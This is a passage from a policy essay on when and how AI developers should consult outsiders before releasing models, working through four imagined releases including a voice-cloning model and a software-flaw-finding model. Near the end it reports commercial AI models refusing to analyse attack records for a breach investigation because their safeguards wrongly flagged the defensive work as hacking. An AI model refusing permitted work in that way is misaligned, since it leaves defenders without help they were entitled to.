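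For a release, the closest equivalent is to ask people about general rules before a particular model exists, including what level of risk should stop a release. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a process with a preset trigger can handle recurring kinds of urgent decisions. But people may change their minds when they learn what a real model does, and general rules can't cover a danger that nobody expected.

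A confidential panel can judge the details a company must keep secret. It should include people who understand the lives at risk as well as computer security experts, and its members should be free to say publicly that they disagreed. The secrecy should also be temporary. People who find a software flaw commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish their findings, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could adopt a similar deadline for publishing its reasons.

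Review after the release can correct a bad choice of safeguards or early users, but not the publication of weights.

### Four releases

The table shows how four imaginary releases fare under the five conditions.

| | Minor update | Voice model | Flaw-finding model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do leaders share the harm? | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Do they know what people abroad want? | Well enough | Only in outline | Partly | No |
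| Can they undo the effects? | Yes | Not past thefts | Not past attacks | No |
| Is the dispute mainly factual? | Yes | Yes, but about local facts | No | No |
| Does redress work? | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely | Almost never |
| Is internal deliberation enough? | Yes | No | Only to start | Usually not |

A developer makes a minor update that corrects how its model reads dates, and keeps the old version available for a month. If the possible losses are a hundredth of those in the earlier calculation, asking people gains less than 0.2 units, and almost any delay would lose more than that. Internal deliberation is enough, provided the company is right that the update is minor. But an update that makes a synthetic voice sound more natural could look minor to engineers and still help criminals deceive bank customers. The developer should therefore publish a list of changes and let anyone challenge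 how they are classified, as agencies do with routine rules.

A company has a voice model that can imitate anyone from a short recording. It works in a language spoken by two million farmers but by none of the company's employees. The company's leaders don't know whose voice a farmer would trust enough to send money, whether local banks can reverse a payment, or how the model might help people who can't read.

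The release is not urgent, and the company can ask its questions without revealing secrets. It should pay a few dozen speakers of the language, and consult their banks and farmers' unions, before it turns the feature on. Principle 18 of the UN's standard for business also calls for such consultation. Leaving the language out for good would be easier, but the company would still be making a decision about the farmers' lives without them. They might want the model once their banks had a way to stop suspicious payments.

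To fix a software flaw, defenders have to find it, write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for people to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one working method. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to model the release of an AI that can find software flaws as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. In the game, neither side gets a head start if both receive the AI at once or if it is withheld from both. The defender does best with early access. Landolt and colleagues also point out that developers' safety frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but neglect when to deploy it.

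This supports restricted early access of the kind Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview. It doesn't show who should get that access, because the game has only one defender, and the estimates of what each side could do with AI came from a panel of language models.

The length of the head start matters too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that early access gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. Suppose a clinic needs six months on average to put protection in place, and well-resourced attackers need about a year to obtain an equivalent model. Under Commey's assumptions about how such times vary, the clinic succeeds about 20% of the time with a six-week head start and 52% of the time with a six-month one.

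The developer can restrict the model immediately without consulting anyone, because a delay could help attackers. It shouldn't decide the list of recipients or the length of the head start alone, since clinics know how long they take to install a patch. It could begin with the makers of the most widely used software, publish its criteria, and ask a confidential panel that includes small hospitals to review the list after 30 days.

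Defenders can also point out needs that developers haven't anticipated. Commey recounts that Hugging Face first tried commercial models when it investigated the July break-in, but they refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers.

**Irrevocable publication of weights.** Suppose the developer wants to publish the flaw-finding model's weights. It can't undo a mistake, few victims could trace an attack back to the model, and every other company with a similar model may be considering the same step. The developer also has little reason to hurry. Its leaders can decide on their own to wait while they consult people, but they shouldn't publish without consulting anyone.

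Waiting too long to release a model also harms people. In Commey's main example, defenders without access take 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, and sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years. After one year, about 50% of the defenders and 39% of those attackers would still lack a substitute, so publication would help a larger share of the defenders than of those attackers. But nearly all petty criminals would gain a tool they couldn't otherwise have obtained. The rates are illustrative, and even accurate ones wouldn't settle how much extra petty crime is acceptable in exchange for better-defended clinics. The people who would bear the crime and the people who need the defence should both be heard.

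Commey warns that a company's own preference is a poor guide to what is best for society. A company protects its subscription revenue by keeping a model on its own servers, and it can hurt a competitor by publishing the weights while harming strangers. Commey recommends a written release memorandum that names the groups affected, estimates each group's chance of getting a similar model anyway, gives the evidence, and lists what would lead the company to reopen the decision.

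A developer could reasonably publish a model's weights without consulting outsiders if equally capable weights were already available to everyone. This may happen often with older models. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026, in which the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a company that wants to publish has an interest in finding its model equivalent to an existing one, so independent testers should check the comparison before the weights go online.
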